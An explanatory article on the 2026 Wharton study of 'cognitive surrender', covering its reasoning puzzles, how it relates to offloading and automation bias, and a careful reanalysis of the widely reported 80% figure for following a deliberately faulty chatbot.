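# Cognitive surrender: the Wharton study of people who let AI think for them

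## Two kinds of thinking and the puzzles that separate them

Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out oneself. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave introduced the term in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which reports three experiments in which more than 1,300 people solved short reasoning puzzles, most of them with access to a chatbot. Participants who opened the chatbot usually gave its answer as their own. In the first experiment, they did so about 80% of the time even on puzzles where the researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give a wrong answer.

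Shaw and Nave wrote the paper at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Gideon Nave is an associate professor of marketing there. He trained in electrical engineering and then in computation and neural systems, according to his Wharton page. Shaw was a postdoctoral researcher with Nave and is now an assistant professor at King's College London. The study was prompted partly by teaching. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw recalls that students' emails no longer had errors or personality, and that answering them sometimes felt like talking to a chatbot.

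Shaw and Nave's paper is a preprint, a manuscript that researchers put online without waiting for a journal to accept it. Its record on SSRN, an online archive for research papers, is dated January 11, 2026. The paper apparently still had no journal in the autumn. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), an October paper on what people retain from checking an AI's output, cites it as an SSRN preprint. In mid-November, Wharton's page on Steven Shaw listed it without a journal but named the journals for two other 2026 papers by Shaw.

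Press coverage had begun by April 2026. The Capitol Forum held a call with the two researchers on April 7, and Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, described the experiments for the psychology news site PsyPost on April 30. Coverage repeated the 80% figure along with the term, for instance in The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. "Coined" is slightly too strong, because the phrase has older theological roots and only its application to AI is new, as Osmani (2026) points out in *Cognitive Surrender*.

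### Fast and slow thinking

The paper's title plays on *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the 2011 book in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized an existing distinction between two kinds of thinking. System 1 thinking is fast, intuitive, and takes no noticeable effort. System 2 thinking is slow and deliberate. People find it tiring, can apply it to only one task at a time, and tend to avoid it. In the examples Nave gave The Capitol Forum, anyone answers two plus two out of habit, but most people have to stop and work out 1,347 times 12.

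The multiplication is tedious, but most adults can do it. Nave's point was that slow thinking often depends less on ability than on motivation. People would probably do the multiplication for $100, but without the money many wouldn't bother unless they enjoy this kind of thinking. Psychologists call that enjoyment "need for cognition" and measure it with a questionnaire.

Doubt can also set off slow thinking. In one influential version of the theory, which Shaw and Nave take from the psychologist Jonathan Evans, people answer from intuition by default and begin to analyse only when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, their name for reasoning that an AI does outside the brain. According to a summary by Wharton Executive Education (2026), they object that Kahneman's framework was made for a world in which all thinking happens inside the human mind.

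Psychologists dispute how sharp the division between the two systems is. Shaw and Nave cite critics including Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, who argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments rest on common principles, and Melnikoff and Bargh, who titled their 2018 critique "The mythical number two". Fast thinking is also not always careless. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* notes that an expert doctor's quick judgment largely reflects accurate pattern recognition built up through practice.

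### The bat and the ball

The Wharton experiments require only a modest version of the distinction. They need puzzles with a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes some work. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of such puzzles. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

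The right answer is 5 cents, but 10 cents is tempting because $1.10 splits so easily into $1 and 10 cents. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, and together they cost *x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10. So 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

Checking the tempting answer is quicker than solving the puzzle, because it takes only two additions and no algebra. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20, which is 10 cents too much. One more step gives the right answer. Each cent off the price of the ball also takes a cent off the price of the bat, so to lower the total by 10 cents, the ball's price has to drop by 5 cents.

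Many people never make the check. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), a paper that tests an AI system called Jev on puzzles of this type, compares Jev's scores with results that Hagendorff and colleagues published in 2023 for 455 people and 150 newly written questions. The people answered correctly 38% of the time, gave the tempting answer 55% of the time, and made other mistakes the remaining 7%. Shaw told The Capitol Forum that people typically get about half right on the seven-puzzle version that the Wharton researchers used. Scores drop when experimenters impose a time limit and rise when they pay for correct answers, as one would expect if correct answers depend on deliberate thought.

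This clustering of mistakes makes the CRT useful for studying whether people check an AI. The experimenter knows in advance which wrong answer people find plausible, and can have a chatbot propose that answer, with a short explanation, on some puzzles and the right answer on others. Participants type in a number, so the experimenter can easily see whether their answer matches the chatbot's. Checking an answer takes seconds and needs no specialist knowledge, so most participants who repeat a wrong answer could have caught it. If the question were about drug doses or tax law, a layperson who accepted a wrong answer might have had no way to tell it was wrong.

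Shaw and Nave had to plant the mistakes because good chatbots now rarely made them. In the 2023 results, GPT-3 (davinci-003) gave the tempting answer 80% of the time and the right one 5% of the time, while ChatGPT-4 got 96% right and almost never gave the tempting one. Shaw and Nave used a later model, GPT-4o, and gave it hidden instructions for each puzzle. Their experiments therefore measure what people do with a wrong answer, not how often chatbots give one.

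Using the tempting answer as the planted mistake makes the chatbot's influence harder to isolate, because many people make that mistake unaided. A participant who reads "10 cents" in the chat window and then types "10 cents" may have taken the answer from the chatbot or may have had it in mind before opening the chat. Measuring the chatbot's effect requires a comparison group that solves the same puzzles without it, and the first Wharton experiment included one.

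The bat-and-ball puzzle is also famous, so some people can answer "5 cents" from memory without reflecting. Participants therefore solved seven puzzles adapted from a set that Manfredi and Nave had reworded in 2022 to get around this. In an invented example of such rewording, a mug and a spoon cost $2.20 together, and the mug costs $2 more than the spoon. The tempting answer is 20 cents and the right one is 10 cents, so remembering "5 cents" doesn't help.

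Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the CRT measures one specific form of thinking, and they want the experiments repeated with everyday decisions, moral judgments and reasoning about probability. Many questions people bring to a chatbot have no single right answer and can't be checked in ten seconds.

### Reading the numbers

The following chapters use a few terms from statistics and experimental design, the first of which is preregistration. Researchers who preregister a study record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they look at the results, so readers can later compare the plan with the paper. Suppose a researcher measures twenty traits and reports that one of them, age, is related to trust in chatbots. By the usual standard of statistical significance, about one in twenty unrelated traits will appear related to that trust by chance. The finding is weak evidence if the researcher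 chose age after seeing the data, and much stronger if the plan named age beforehand. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three experiments and the analysis that pools them. This guards against picking out convenient results, but it can't guarantee that the puzzles resemble ordinary use of AI or that "surrender" is the right word for what the participants did.

Percent and percentage points are easy to confuse. If a share rises from 40% to 50%, it has gone up by 10 percentage points, but by 25 percent, because 10 is a quarter of 40. In the Wharton study's first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, against 65.3 for participants without it. The Next Web confused the two measures when it reported confidence levels "11.7% higher". The increase was 11.7 percentage points, or about 18%.

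Shaw and Nave give many of their results as odds ratios, which are harder to read. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not. Someone who solves 8 out of 10 puzzles has odds of 8 to 2, or 4, and someone who solves 5 has odds of 5 to 5, or 1. The odds ratio between them is 4, although the better solver got only 1.6 times as many puzzles right. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds.

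Pooling their experiments, Shaw and Nave write that correct responding was "over 16 times greater" when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. This is an odds ratio of 16.07, and participants did not get sixteen times as many puzzles right. That would have required them to solve fewer than 7% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, and in the first experiment they solved 31.5% of those. The ratio also comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences in people's ability and puzzles' difficulty, and such models generally produce larger ratios than the raw percentages would.

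An experiment can compare different people with each other, or compare the same people under different conditions. To find out whether coffee makes people type faster, researchers could give coffee to fifty people and water to fifty others, or they could time the same fifty people on a day with coffee and a day without. The second method accounts for some people typing faster to begin with, so it can detect smaller effects with fewer participants, but the first test may influence the second.

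The first Wharton experiment used both methods. The researchers randomly assigned 121 people to work without a chatbot and 238 to have one available, then compared the two groups. For each of the 238, they also randomly varied whether the chatbot would be right or wrong on each puzzle. This design doesn't prevent one puzzle from affecting the next. A participant who catches the chatbot in a mistake on the second puzzle may well be warier of it on the third.

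## What cognitive surrender means, and how it differs from cognitive offloading and automation bias

Shaw and Nave built System 3 into a broader Tri-System Theory and ran their experiments to test it. The theory sets out six routes a person can take from a question to an answer, and cognitive surrender is one of them. Critics doubt that it needed a new name, because psychologists already used "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work to a tool and "automation bias" for trusting a machine too much.

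### System 3 and the six routes

Shaw and Nave define System 3 by four properties. It is external because it runs on machines outside the nervous system, and automated because algorithms do the work. It is data-driven, so its answers reflect the data behind it, including any gaps and biases. It is also dynamic, responding in real time to what a person types. A printed train timetable is external but has none of the other properties. A pocket calculator has all of them except being data-driven, since it isn't trained on data.

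An example makes the six routes easier to follow. Suppose a traveller in an unfamiliar city has a 2 p.m. flight and must decide when to leave the hotel. The airline asks passengers to arrive two hours early and the train to the airport takes 75 minutes, so the traveller should leave by 10:45.

A traveller who settles on noon because it feels about right is taking the route that Shaw and Nave call intuition. Deliberation starts the same way, but the traveller then remembers that the airport is a long way out, doubts the first answer, and does the subtraction. Neither route involves a machine, and both were already part of the older theory of two systems.

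In offloading, the traveller realises that they still need to know how long the train ride takes, asks a chatbot, and then works out when to leave on their own. In surrender, the traveller thinks briefly about not being late and asks the chatbot when to leave. It replies "11:30", with a short explanation, and the traveller leaves at 11:30. The train arrives at 12:45, only 75 minutes before the flight. The traveller knew about the two-hour rule and could have caught the mistake with a little arithmetic.

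Autopilot involves even less thought than surrender, in which the traveller at least has a brief intuition before deferring to the AI. On autopilot, the traveller forwards the booking email to an AI assistant without reading it, gets up to go when the phone buzzes, and never considers the question.

Shaw and Nave group the remaining possibilities as hybrid routes. The traveller may compare "11:30" with the airline's rule and leave at 10:45 instead, or may check a correct answer and then adopt it. Someone who simply followed the chatbot may later make up a reason for when they left. Someone who has asked chatbots about dozens of trips may start to make first guesses that resemble the chatbot's.

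The experiments do not isolate all six. Jim Shimabukuro, editor of the online ETC Journal, wrote a critique of the paper with help from the AI model Claude. He argues that the experiments could not have measured autopilot, because the puzzles are designed to provoke an intuitive answer first. His argument holds for anyone who reads the puzzle. A participant could have pasted it into the chat without reading it, but the final answer would look the same as in surrender.

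The other routes have the same problem, because they also describe what goes on in a person's head. A traveller who walks out at 11:30 may have surrendered, been on autopilot, or checked the answer and made a mistake. Shaw and Nave had to infer the route from the outcome. On trials where the chatbot was wrong, they counted following it as surrender and overriding it with the right answer as offloading. The offloading label fits only loosely, because their own theory lists overriding the AI among the hybrid routes.

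The line between offloading and surrender also depends on what counts as the whole task. The traveller who asked only about the train took "75 minutes" on trust too. This counts as offloading because the train ride was one part of a larger question. But the departure time is also one part of planning a trip, and a traveller who lets the chatbot choose it may be thinking hard about everything else. This ambiguity hardly arises with a Cognitive Reflection Test puzzle, because the puzzle is the whole task and someone who takes the chatbot's answer has nothing else to think about.

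### What the older terms cover

Shaw and Nave take the term "cognitive offloading" from a 2016 review by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) summarise the review's definition as using one's physical surroundings or body to reduce mental strain. Their examples are tilting one's head to read a sideways page and saving passwords on a computer instead of memorising them.

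That definition doesn't require people to stay in charge of the reasoning. Shaw and Nave add this requirement by describing offloading as the strategic outsourcing of a discrete task, such as arithmetic on a calculator. Risko now uses the word more broadly. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short article he co-wrote, gives the example of a student with a maths problem who might ask an AI how to approach it, ask for a solution and review it, or have the AI submit the answer. The article describes the last option as offloading the work "entirely". Shaw and Nave would call it surrender, or perhaps autopilot.

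Familiar tools are hard to place even in the narrower scheme. In the passage that introduces surrender, Shaw and Nave mention following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets, but they later give GPS navigation as an example of offloading. In *Offloading?*, the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner reserves "offloading" for cases such as jotting down the intermediate steps of a sum, where the paper stores information and the person still does the thinking. When a machine does the thinking, Kirschner calls it "outsourcing". The post also treats calculators both ways, first listing them among the tools that leave the thinking to the user and a few paragraphs later describing their use as outsourcing.

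Automation bias is an older term from research on people, such as pilots, who work with automated aids. Shaw and Nave credit the term to a 1996 book chapter by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, explains the two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag.

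A traveller makes an error of commission by boarding the train an app recommends even though the platform sign shows a different destination. Another traveller never checks the departure board because the app usually reports cancellations, and so misses one the app failed to report. This is an error of omission. The Wharton experiments cover only errors of commission, because the chatbot's planted mistakes were wrong answers, not missing warnings.

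*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, describes a strict measure of automation bias that Goddard and colleagues proposed in a 2012 review. Researchers count only the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the aid's wrong answer, which leaves out mistakes the person would have made anyway. The method requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. The Wharton participants gave one final answer per puzzle, so the first experiment relied on its comparison group instead.

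The following table compares the three terms, with offloading in Shaw and Nave's narrower sense.

| | Cognitive offloading | Cognitive surrender | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person hand over? | A defined part of the task | The judgment itself | Too much of the checking or watching |
| Does the person still reason? | Yes, and uses the tool's output in doing so | Hardly at all | Possibly, but not well enough to catch the error |
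| Does it require an error? | No | No | Yes, as researchers usually measure it |
| How could someone observe it? | The person can show how the tool's output fits into their own working | The person adopts right and wrong answers alike without checking them | The person drops a correct judgment for wrong advice, or misses a problem that the aid did not flag |

Cognitive surrender and automation bias overlap when someone adopts a wrong answer without checking it, but either can occur without the other. A traveller who accepts a correct departure time from an AI without thinking about it has surrendered, but this is not automation bias because there was no error. If a pilot misses a fault because no alarm sounded, that is automation bias without surrender, since the pilot did not adopt an answer.

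### Is surrender a new idea?

In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that people who surrender adopt the AI's decision as their own without recognising that they have handed the decision over. Shaw adds that control shifts from the person to the AI, and says "that distinction didn't have a name before this paper."

"Cognitive surrender" may not have been the first term for what it describes. Shaw and Nave's paper lists "epistemic outsourcing", which it credits to a 2016 book by the philosopher Michael Lynch, among the neighbouring ideas. Not everyone has since adopted the paper's vocabulary. *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on repetitive information-seeking with AI, uses "offloading" for the whole range and divides it into three grades. Assistive offloading helps with memory or processing, as when a researcher asks an AI to convert a unit.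 Substitutive offloading replaces a whole operation, such as reading and summarising the literature. Disruptive offloading replaces the person's own reflection and self-regulation, and so comes close to surrender. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026) uses "cognitive deference" and "cognitive offloading" almost interchangeably, and includes delegating judgment under both.

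The behaviour could be new even if the names for it are not. People have long deferred to doctors and lawyers, but Shaw points out that an expert knows one field and isn't always available. Human experts also hesitate, qualify their advice, and sometimes admit they don't know, which prompts the listener to weigh what they say. A chatbot is available at any hour on almost any subject and, in Shaw's view, shows few signs of doubt.

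AI's fluency may matter as much as its range. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues count the models behind chatbots among the first artifacts that can produce long, original and fitting text across many subjects. Until recently, only people could write such text. Readers therefore tend to see a mind behind it, and knowing that they are reading a program's output may not stop them. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

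Older aids were also too specialised to allow a general habit of deferring. Someone who relied too much on a cockpit warning system still had to think for themselves about money, meals and their children's schooling. With a chatbot, they can defer on all of these. That is a good reason to study whether people form such a habit, but the Wharton experiments can't show that they do, because they tested only one type of puzzle in a single session.

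Some definitions of automation bias already fit cognitive surrender closely, which is the case against calling surrender a new concept. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, defines automation bias as "uncritically" deferring to technology one considers more capable than oneself. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, which discusses military AI, defines it as handing judgment to machines when one shouldn't, a definition that combines automation bias, offloading and surrender.

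The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of it. Shaw and Nave likewise list a desire for "cognitive ease" among the likely causes of cognitive surrender.

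Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias concerns specific errors, whereas surrender is "a broader disposition of epistemic dependence", meaning a general readiness to rely on the AI for what one believes. They add that people who surrender don't just follow the AI but stop deliberating altogether. The contrast between an error and a disposition is weak, because the Safety Report also treats automation bias as a tendency. The claim about deliberation is more promising, because researchers could test it. A person who notices contrary evidence and dismisses it shows automation bias by the Safety Report's definition, but is still thinking about the question and so has not surrendered, unlike someone who never looked for evidence.

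To tell these two people apart, an experimenter would need to know what each considered before answering. One way to find out would be to ask them to justify their answers, since Shaw and Nave predict that people who surrender will give shorter justifications. Their experiments did not test this, because participants only had to answer each puzzle with a number. More generally, Shimabukuro seems right to complain that Shaw and Nave never show that their theory predicts any behaviour that automation bias would not.

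The clearest difference between automation bias and cognitive surrender is that automation bias is always a failing, while surrender need not be. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be the best choice. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that there are many cases in which "turning off thought can be a good thing."

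Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, reach a compatible view from philosophy. They treat thinking for oneself as a matter of degree and say it includes trusting others with good reason. Suppose two travellers accept a chatbot's departure times without checking them. One compared the chatbot's times with the timetable on twenty earlier trips, and the other has never checked. By Bracker and van Woudenberg's standard, the first is thinking more independently. Shaw and Nave's definition does not distinguish between the two travellers, since both adopt today's answer with minimal scrutiny.

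If cognitive surrender can be sensible, the name is an odd choice. The sociologist Mark Carrigan objects to the term "cognitive outsourcing" because it "is a verdict". Anyone who uses it has already assumed that the technology prevents people from developing their skills, although some uses may and others may not. His objection applies even more strongly to "surrender", because the everyday word implies defeat.

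### Is AI a third system of thought?

Massimo Chiriatti and four colleagues gave AI a number alongside System 1 and System 2 more than a year before Shaw and Nave's preprint. Their two-page article, "The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking", appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. Shaw and Nave cite it for the idea that a ready-made AI answer can arrive before any intuitive response, as on the autopilot route.

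The idea that thinking can extend beyond the head is older still. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that something outside the head is part of a person's mind if it plays the role that an internal process would otherwise play. They called this the extended mind. In their best-known example, a man with memory loss writes new information in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memory.

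Shaw and Nave say their theory builds on this work, but they also describe System 3 as a "co-agent in reasoning" that can displace or override a person's own thinking. These two ideas are hard to combine. If the AI is part of the traveller's own mind, accepting its answer is no more a surrender than trusting one's memory. If it is an outside agent, it resembles an adviser, and people don't usually count their doctor or a well-travelled friend as a third system of their own thinking. Shaw and Nave respond that System 3 stays outside the head while its outputs become part of how a person thinks and acts, but this is also true of a doctor's advice.

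The extended mind may be the wrong model for the Wharton experiments. According to *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, the abstract of an April 2026 conference talk, a technology becomes part of someone's thinking only when it is deeply embedded in their mental habits. The speaker expects students to reach this point with AI and find it as natural to use as their own memory. A chat window that participants could open during seven puzzles hardly meets that standard, even if many of them already used ChatGPT.

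A person can accept the idea of the extended mind without approving of everything that enters it. According to *Doom Researching*, Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI and concluded that such systems can in principle become part of a person's thinking. Clark also asks people to practise "extended cognitive hygiene" by being as careful about the thinking they let an AI do for them as about what they let into their own minds.

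In *Extended Virtue Epistemology*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that a process running partly outside a person's head can give them knowledge, but that there are limits to how far intellectual virtue can be extended in this way. The conference abstract applies this view to education. A student who hands a calculation to a machine can't also hand over the character traits that make a good thinker, which on most accounts include curiosity and care with evidence.

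*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), a study of students' mathematics practice, describes a distinction by Pritchard that is similar to Shaw and Nave's. In its account of Pritchard's 2026 work, ordinary offloading leaves the person in control of the overall process of reasoning, while generative AI makes a different pattern possible. A philosopher and two marketing researchers see a similar difference, which suggests that it is more than a new label. Their agreement doesn't settle whether the difference is one of kind or only of how much a person hands over.

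Guingrich and colleagues, whose paper dates from the same month as Shaw and Nave's, take the second view. They describe a "special case" of offloading in which people let AI form their beliefs for them. This has three conditions: the belief must depend on what the AI produced, the person must reason from the belief or act on it, and the belief must keep guiding them afterwards. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries and, on its suggestion, goes to Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there. In time, other people come to associate the newcomer with a "posh" crowd they never chose to join, and then the newcomer does too.

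The newcomer may feel independent throughout, because the conditions concern where a belief came from, not how it feels to hold it. Guingrich and colleagues describe belief offloading as gradual, and they use the third condition to distinguish it from "one-off reliance". The Wharton experiments could capture only the early stages, because participants typed in an answer from the chatbot but the researchers didn't ask them a week later whether they still believed it.

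## The first Wharton experiment: what the 80 percent figure measures

In the first Wharton experiment, participants who asked the chatbot about a puzzle and got a wrong answer gave that answer as their own 80% of the time. This figure excludes the roughly half of puzzles on which they didn't open the chatbot. It also includes mistakes they would have made without help. A rough estimate from the published results suggests that the chatbot caused about a third of the wrong answers counted in the 80%.

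### How the experiment worked

A university behavioral laboratory recruited the 359 participants, who each worked through the seven puzzles in a private cubicle. Of these participants, 121 had no chatbot and 238 could use one if they wanted.

In the second group, every puzzle came with a chat window connected to GPT-4o. Participants could ignore it, ask it one question or talk to it at length. The hidden instructions controlled only GPT-4o's answer to the puzzle on the screen. Shaw told The Capitol Forum that participants could also have chatted with it about Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards.

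For a puzzle like the one about the mug and the spoon, the chatbot would give the right answer, 10 cents, on an accurate trial and confidently give the tempting wrong answer, 20 cents, on a faulty one. It added a short explanation in both cases. The trial type was randomized separately for each person and puzzle, so hard puzzles were no more likely than easy ones to come with a wrong answer. Participants could then enter any answer they liked.

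Nobody told participants during the task whether their answers were right, so they could discover that the chatbot made mistakes only by catching one. Few had much opportunity, because the average participant opened the chatbot on three or four of the seven puzzles and saw about two wrong answers.

After the puzzles, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers. They also filled in questionnaires on their trust in AI, need for cognition and dislike of leaving questions open, and took a two-minute reasoning test.

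Researchers could run a simpler experiment by showing everyone the same "AI-generated answer" and asking what they think. Shaw told Dolan that this differs from letting people decide whether, when and how to consult a live chatbot. Making the chatbot optional let the researchers see how often people ask for help at all. But the people who asked selected themselves, which makes the 80% harder to interpret.

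### What the 80% counts

Shaw and Nave report these results for the first experiment:

| | No chatbot | Accurate trials | Faulty trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant opened the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Participant gave the chatbot's answer, if they opened it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Participant answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The famous figure is the 79.8% in the second row (95% confidence interval 75.9% to 83.4%). It is a follow rate: of the trials where participants consulted the chatbot, the share on which their answer matched the chatbot's. Pooling all three experiments gives 73.2%.

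The 238 participants faced 1,666 puzzles in total. If chance split these evenly between accurate and faulty chatbot answers, the chatbot was set to be wrong on about 833. Participants opened it on about 440 of those and gave its wrong answer on about 351, which is 42% of the roughly 833 puzzles.

The Next Web wrote that people "accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time". This is literally defensible, since nobody can accept an answer they haven't seen, but readers who don't know that the chatbot was optional will probably think four out of five participants were misled on any given puzzle. Shaw gave Dolan the same figure but specified that it was "conditional on chat use".

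The 80% is also a share of answers, not of people. Someone who opened the chatbot on all seven puzzles counts seven times as much as someone who opened it once. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely both to open the chatbot and to follow its mistakes, so the figure gives them extra weight. It doesn't measure what more reluctant participants would have done with the chatbot's answers on puzzles where they didn't open it.

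When participants consulted the chatbot, they overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. If nobody had ever checked an answer or compared it with their own, those two rates would have been the same. Some participants therefore noticed some of the mistakes, although they still accepted four in five wrong answers overall.

### How many answers the chatbot spoiled

Participants without a chatbot got 54.2% of their answers wrong, and most wrong answers on such puzzles are the tempting one. Someone who opened a faulty chatbot and ignored its reply would therefore match it about half the time, so the 80% figure should be compared with a baseline of about half rather than zero.

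The group without a chatbot is a better starting point. Its members answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly, against 31.5% on faulty trials in the other group, a drop of 14.3 percentage points. Because participants were assigned at random, the two groups should have been about equally good at the puzzles. Shaw and Nave report this drop but don't calculate how large it was on the trials where people opened the chatbot.

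Consider 100 faulty trials. Without a chatbot, participants would have answered about 46 of them correctly, but they managed only about 32, so they lost about 14 right answers. They opened the chatbot on about 53 of the 100. If it could change an answer only where someone opened it, all the losses happened on those 53:

(45.8 − 31.5) ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27

That is 27 fewer correct answers for every 100 trials on which participants consulted the chatbot. They gave the chatbot's wrong answer on about 80 of those trials. By this estimate, about 27 of those 80 answers would have been right without the chatbot, and the other 53 would have been wrong anyway. Medical researchers make the same kind of calculation when some patients in a drug trial never take the drug. They compare everyone who was offered the drug with everyone who wasn't, and attribute the whole difference to those who took it.

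The estimate is right only if the chatbot had no effect while its window was closed, which may not be quite true. Participants who knew that help was available may have tried less hard even when they didn't use it. In that case, some of the losses happened while the window was closed, and 27 is too high. But participants who noticed the chatbot make a mistake may have been more careful on later puzzles, which would make 27 too low.

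When participants consulted the chatbot on a faulty trial, they could only be right by overriding it, so they were right on at most 20.2% of those trials. Their accuracy across all faulty trials was 31.5%, so they must have been right on at least 44% of the ones where they left the chatbot closed. That is close to the 45.8% scored by the group without a chatbot, so there is no obvious sign of slacking. But the people who left the chatbot closed may have been better at the puzzles to begin with, so this isn't proof.

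The calculation also gives only the net loss. If a suspicious reply prompted some people to think again and find the right answer, others must have lost more than 27 right answers because of the chatbot for the net loss to be 27. The calculation also relies on the assumption that people who lost a right answer gave the chatbot's answer instead of making some other mistake.

The estimate is also uncertain because of chance. Judging by the paper's standard errors, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 36 per 100 consulted trials. That range is probably too narrow, because the standard errors are about the size one would expect if every answer came from a different person. Each participant actually gave seven answers, and someone who solves one puzzle is more likely to solve the next.

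The 27 lost answers are better compared with the number participants would have got right on their own than with the 80, many of which would have been wrong anyway. Participants were right on at most 20 of every 100 faulty trials in which they consulted the AI. Adding back the 27 lost answers means they would have been right on at most 47 on their own. The wrong replies therefore led them to miss at least 27 of those 47, or more than half of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

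This is better evidence of surrender than the 80 percent figure. A person who would have worked out "10 cents" without the chat, but typed "20 cents" after reading it, was able to answer correctly. They either didn't work out the answer or worked it out and then deferred to the chat.

### How large is the effect?

Shaw and Nave's own headline measure of surrender compares accurate trials with faulty ones. Participants answered correctly on 71.0% of accurate trials and 31.5% of faulty trials, a gap of 39.5 percentage points. They also report that the odds of a right answer were about 14 times lower on faulty trials. That figure comes from a statistical model, and the raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 5.

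They express the same gap as Cohen's *h* of 0.81. Cohen's *h* measures the distance between two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%, where a change of a few points means more:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

With 0.710 and 0.315, the two terms are about 2.00 and 1.19, and their difference is 0.81. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

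The gap between accurate and faulty trials would exist even if nobody surrendered. A participant might check every reply carefully, reject the wrong ones, and accept a right one only after following the explanation. They would still do better on accurate trials, because a good explanation helps with puzzles they couldn't have solved alone. Part of the 0.81 therefore reflects help from good explanations rather than surrender.

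Comparing faulty trials with the group that had no chatbot excludes the benefit of correct chatbot answers. Using that group's accuracy of 0.458 in place of 0.710 gives an *h* of about 0.3, which is between small and medium. This figure averages over all faulty trials, including the nearly half on which participants never saw the wrong answer. It therefore measures the effect of having an unreliable chatbot available, while the loss of 27 points measures the effect of consulting it.

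### Was the chatbot worth having?

The chatbot was right about as often as it was wrong, so its overall effect depends on both the accurate and the faulty trials. Assuming equal numbers of each, participants who had the chatbot answered (71.0 + 31.5) ÷ 2, or about 51%, of the puzzles correctly, compared with 45.8% for those without it. That is about 3.6 puzzles out of seven, compared with 3.2. The paper does not report this average, which is calculated here from its results. The published standard errors are consistent with an even split, since they are about what 833 trials of each kind would produce.

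A chatbot that was wrong half the time made people slightly more accurate overall, though the difference is small enough that chance could account for some of it. A right reply raised accuracy by 25.2 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.3. The gain was larger because participants started out with more wrong answers to correct than right answers to lose, and because they rejected wrong replies more often than right ones.

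The same figures give a break-even point. If the chatbot is right on a share *s* of the puzzles, accuracy with it is 71.0*s* + 31.5(1 − *s*), which equals 45.8 when *s* is about 0.36. Participants who behaved as these did would score higher with a chatbot than without one if it was right more than about 36% of the time. But people might consult a chatbot less, or start checking its answers, if it were wrong on two puzzles out of three.

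Real chatbots do much better than that on these puzzles. With one that was right 96% of the time, as ChatGPT-4 was in 2023, the same formula gives an accuracy of 69%, far above what people achieved alone. Participants who already used ChatGPT had some reason to expect good answers, but the researchers had secretly made the tool much worse than the one they knew. Following it without checking may have been a sensible habit before the experiment, even though it was a poor strategy during it.

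Nave largely accepts this point. He told The Capitol Forum that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it", and that anyone would expect good advice to raise people's scores. For him, the key finding is that people score lower than they do alone when the AI is wrong, while people who have the AI are more confident. He added that AI is often wrong in real life and that people often have no good way to check.

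He is right to prefer the drop in accuracy to the follow rate. People's own mistakes can explain a large part of the 80%, but they can't explain why participants with a faulty chatbot did worse than similar people without one. Still, "worse off than without AI" describes only the faulty trials. Whether AI leaves someone worse off in daily life depends on how often it errs on the questions they ask and how serious those errors are, since one bad answer about a medicine could outweigh a hundred good ones about recipes.

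Checking the AI's answers could have raised participants' average score from 51% to about 58%, if they had kept all their gains on trials where the AI was right and just matched the unaided group on trials where it was wrong.

### Beyond the laboratory

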